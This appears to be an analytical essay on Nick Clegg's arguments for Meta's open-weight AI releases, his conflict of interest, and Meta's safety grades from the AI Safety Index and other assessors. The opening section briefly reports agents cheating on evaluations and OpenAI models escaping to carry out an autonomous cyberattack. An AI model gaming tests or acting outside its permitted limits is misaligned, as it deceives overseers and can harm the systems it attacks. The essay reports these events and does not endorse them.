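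Cheating by agents is also a different danger from the one Hall described. The greater worry about open release is that someone will deliberately alter a model, and the model's score at release cannot rule that out.

Keeping weights private does not prevent accidents. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack in July 2026, and that OpenAI then revealed its own models had carried it out. A company that has kept its weights private can at least shut its models down after such an incident.

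### Meta's policy after Clegg

Meta became more cautious after Clegg left. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in his statement *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He conceded part of Sutskever's argument by making openness depend on how powerful the model is.

Meta still supports open releases. It signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 2026 industry letter that makes much the same argument about competition and American leadership as Clegg's 2024 post. But Meta no longer leads in open models. In July 2026, AISI chose two open models as contenders for the strongest in cybersecurity, and both were Chinese.

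## Was Clegg a neutral voice, and what does Meta's safety record show?

Clegg was not a neutral voice. Until early 2025 Meta paid him to put its views to governments and the public, and his case for open release was also the company's. Meta stood to gain if governments regulated AI lightly and let companies publish model weights. When Bronwen Maddox remarked at Chatham House that he was, reasonably enough, "speaking for Meta", he did not object. But his job does not determine whether he was right about AI. Outside assessors have rated Meta's safety practices poorly, though most of those ratings date from after he left.

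### What Meta gained from openness

Meta makes its money from advertising, and Clegg was fairly frank about its business reasons for giving Llama away. He told Chatham House that Meta did so partly because it felt it could afford to, since selling access to the model was not crucial to its business. Other developers had spent billions and wanted the money back, which he called a legitimate choice.

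Meta therefore gave up less by releasing its models openly than a company like OpenAI would have, and it probably benefited in some ways. A good free model makes it harder for rivals to charge high prices for theirs. Strict rules on published weights would also have hurt Meta more than a company that kept its models on its own servers.

In the same conversation, Clegg also argued that Meta should be allowed to train AI on Europeans' public data. He called the EU's resistance "perverse" because it would leave Europe with models that knew little about Europe, and he urged Britain to be more nimble. That may be good advice, but Meta was lobbying for the same thing.

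Clegg sometimes marked an opinion as his own, as when he predicted that the world's attitudes to online speech would become more fragmented and called this "probably my view rather than Meta view". He did not do this for his remarks about guessing machines and a distant apocalypse, so the audience could not tell whether they were his own judgement or the company's position.

### The reviews of his book

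Criticism of Clegg as a company spokesman intensified when his book came out in September 2025, months after he had left Meta. Albergotti reported that critics saw him as an apologist for an out-of-control industry, and quoted a *Telegraph* review that mocked the book's cheerfulness, including its confidence that AI will not kill us all. In *Nick Clegg’s Meta morality*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2025) suggested that a more accurate title for the book would be *Don't Shoot the (Facebook) Messenger*.

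*In New Book, Nick Clegg Can't Stop Spinning Meta* (Paul Barrett, 2025) makes the fullest case against Clegg. Barrett, who followed Meta for years as a policy analyst at New York University, describes Clegg's work at Meta as "damage control". He writes that in 2019 Meta and other technology companies quietly began funding the American Edge Project, a lobbying campaign against regulation that looked like a grassroots movement. Clegg's book does not mention the project. Clegg writes that Meta does far more to stop bad content than the law requires. Barrett replies that the law requires so little partly because of Meta's own lobbying.

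Barrett also disputes the evidence from the Facebook experiments during the 2020 election, which Clegg had cited at Chatham House to argue that people exaggerate technology's power over voters. Barrett says the changes to people's feeds were too brief, and their effects too hard to separate from other influences, to prove much.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt accused Clegg of giving "Meta's party line", in a *Guardian* review that the Taipei Times (2025) reprinted. Haidt says Clegg took much of his defence of social media word for word from an essay Meta had published in 2022 to rebut one of Haidt's own. He also cites an email from August 2021, which came out in a lawsuit against Meta. In it, Clegg told Zuckerberg that it was "increasingly urgent" to address concerns about how Meta's products affected young people's mental health, and that the company's work on the problem was understaffed.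 Zuckerberg did not reply. In the book, Clegg argues that social media and the decline in teenagers' mental health are merely correlated.

The email is the best evidence that Clegg's public case for Meta left out worries he had expressed inside the company, though he deserves credit for raising them. But the email is about teenagers and Instagram, and no comparable document has surfaced showing that he privately worried about Llama or losing control of AI. The reviews generally contain little about AI. Barrett dismisses the book's discussion of AI's future and of the internet breaking up as "superficial, trite, or both", without going into the arguments.

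Clegg anticipated the charge, writing that the book's real purpose was to raise the alarm about the future of the internet, not to defend himself, Meta or big tech. New Digital Age, a trade publication, expected many people to think he was still spinning for Meta but called the book a valuable contribution. Clegg also mildly criticized his old company, telling Albergotti that Meta needed "to do more on the why" of its AI work and that technology companies were moving too fast to think about the "minefield" ahead of them.

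### Does the conflict of interest matter?

Clegg's motives do not make his arguments wrong. His comparison of AI with earlier moral panics would be just as strong or weak if a professor had made it, and anyone can check whether other companies were releasing open models in 2023.

Clegg's job at Meta matters more for claims that listeners had to take on trust, such as his BBC claim about Llama 2's safety, which outsiders had barely had time to check. An employee with a reason to reassure people is a weak source for that kind of claim.

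Another reply is that the other side had motives too. Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were spreading fear of extinction, as Business Insider (2023) reported. According to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, Ng called that fear a weapon for lobbyists seeking laws that would badly damage open-source developers. A licensing system, for example, could put a small company out of business but would only inconvenience a rich one.

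This is a fair warning about some of the people who asked for regulation, but Ng had interests of his own. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) notes that he co-founded two education companies, Coursera and DeepLearning.AI. His argument also has the same weakness as the attack on Clegg, because a company can profit from a true warning. If financial interest is a reason to discount Clegg, it is also a reason to discount OpenAI and Ng. People with no AI product to sell disagree about the danger too.

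Clegg's best defence is that he was still dismissing apocalyptic warnings in October 2026, after Meta had stopped paying him, which suggests he believed what he had been saying. But that does not make him independent. People who have defended a position for years tend to go on believing it, and Clegg is now a technology investor and a director of Nscale, which earns more when demand for AI grows. Still, an investor who only wanted to promote the industry would not have called its valuations "crazy" or asked for binding standards.

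### How the AI Safety Index works

Meta's conduct is separate from Clegg's sincerity. If a company tells the public not to worry, people can reasonably ask how carefully it handles the risks itself. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has graded Meta four times.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the method. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from its own publications, test results, news reports and a survey that they send to the company. A panel of outside experts, seven of them in the July 2026 edition, then grades each company in six domains:

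- **Risk assessment:** how well the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- **Current harms:** how the models perform on safety tests, how the company has handled serious incidents, and its military work.
- **Safety frameworks:** the company's published plans for managing severe risks.
- **Existential safety:** whether it has a credible strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
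- **Governance and accountability:** whether its structure puts safety ahead of profit, and whether staff can safely report problems.
- **Information sharing:** what it discloses about its models and risks, and how it engages with regulation.

Reviewers grade only the domains they know about and decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A counts as 4, a D as 1 and an F as 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain averages.

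### Meta's grades

Meta ranked last of six companies in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, the first edition of the index. Its score of 0.65 was just below a D-. It got an F for its safety framework and its existential safety strategy. It also got an F for transparency and communication, even though it had heavily emphasized its openness.

The Future of Life Institute raised Meta's grade to a D in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and gave it another D in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Meta's grade rose to a D+ in July 2026.

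| Edition | Meta's overall grade | Meta's place | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Best company's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F (0.65) | 6th of 6 | F | F | C (2.13) |
| July 2025 | D (1.06) | 5th of 7 | D+ | F | C+ (2.64) |
| December 2025 | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 | D+ | F | C+ (2.67) |
| July 2026 | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 | C- | F | C+ (2.66) |

Meta rose to fourth place in large part because other companies' scores fell. Its December 2025 score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in July 2026, because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai had both dropped below 0.9 by then. The scores are only roughly comparable, since the institute has changed some of the panel and some of what it measures, adding military work and major incidents in 2026, for example.

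### What the panel said about Meta

A company's safety framework lists the abilities that would make a model too dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. The full December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive. Meta's was the only framework with thresholds based on outcomes, which means roughly that Meta looked at the harm a model could help someone cause. But the report said Meta had set the trigger for protective measures too high, and that it was unclear who at the company would make the decision.

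In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers praised Meta for "strong threat modeling" (working out in detail how someone might misuse a model) but thought the company did too little about chemical and biological risks. They also criticized Meta for not disclosing its thresholds and for a framework that gave its board no power over whether to release a model. The board's lack of power matters more at a company that publishes model weights, since the company cannot recall them.

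Reviewers also said that Meta had backslid on its pledge to pause, meaning to stop developing or releasing a model if it gets close to a danger threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, so they can continue if they expect their rivals to. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel called this "moving the goalposts".

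Some of the criticism concerned Meta's conduct rather than catastrophe. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety and incidents involving its sexual companion chatbots. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

### How much the grades prove

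The institute is a campaigning organisation. Its president, Max Tegmark, used the summer 2025 results to argue that binding safety standards were "the only solution", and Axios quotes him saying a year later that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The panel is independent of the companies, but some of its members had already taken positions opposed to Clegg's. David Krueger, for example, initiated the short May 2023 statement that warned of extinction from AI.

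Some of the marks also depend on agreeing with the institute about the danger. The 2026 edition measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company whose leaders shared Clegg's views would lose marks on both, so using those marks as evidence that he was wrong would be circular. Most of the other measures do not have this problem, because someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can still want outsiders to test a model and want to know who has the authority to stop its release.

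The grades mostly measure a company's practices and disclosure, and only to a small extent the harm its AI has done. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety work from good work that a company keeps quiet about, and that it cannot verify what companies report. Meta did not answer the summer 2025 survey, which may have lowered its grade, but it did answer in 2026.

No company has done well. The highest overall grade in any edition is a C+, and in July 2026 no company got above a D+ for existential safety. Meta got an F in that domain, as did five other companies. But its overall score was about half of Anthropic's, so the industry's poor results do not fully excuse Meta's.

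Only the December 2024 edition covers a period when Clegg worked at Meta. Meta's F in that edition is relevant to how far people should have trusted the company's reassurances while he was giving them. It is weaker evidence about him personally, since he worked on policy and did not test models. Meta's later improvement and its weakened pause pledge both came after he left.

### Other assessors

Other assessors have also found Meta's record weak, though not always the worst. While Clegg was still at Meta, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored companies' published safety policies and gave Meta 48%, against 75% for Google DeepMind. Meta did well on research into AI's risks and lost most of its points on security.

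The French nonprofit SaferAI scores safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that 0% means a framework does not mention something and 100% means the company does it in an exemplary way. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Meta 22%, behind Anthropic at 35% and OpenAI at 33% but slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. These scores are not entirely independent of the AI Safety Index, which uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its research to grade frameworks.

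Meta scored higher on transparency in Clegg's last year at the company than in the year after. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta's score in its index of how much AI developers disclose fell from 60 out of 100 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Stanford had changed its criteria, and the average score also fell, from 58 to 40, but Meta went from slightly above average to well below it.

### Clegg on accountability

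Meta did not respond when TIME asked for comment on its F grade in December 2024, and Clegg does not seem to have responded to the index directly. His general answer to questions about accountability changed between 2024 and 2026.

At Chatham House, Clegg pointed to Meta's published figures and audits, and to the Oversight Board, a kind of independent court for Facebook and Instagram posts. He gave the example of a user whose cat picture Facebook removed as a demonic symbol. The board could tell Meta "You idiots, it was just a cat", and Meta would have to restore the post. These were real checks, but they applied to content moderation, and he described no outside body that could overrule Meta's decisions about releasing AI models.

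By September 2026 Clegg wanted common standards for AI companies instead of voluntary checks, and the record of company frameworks supports him. A company can rewrite its own commitments when they become inconvenient, which it can't do with a standard that binds every company. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat because companies did not record what they had changed and why.

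Clegg's version need not include testing before release, which earns credit in the index. He also would not apply his argument to his former employer. Constantin writes that the interviewer in Amsterdam asked about reports that Zuckerberg had pushed back on a proposed AI standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Clegg replied that he no longer spoke for Meta and had not followed Zuckerberg's comments.
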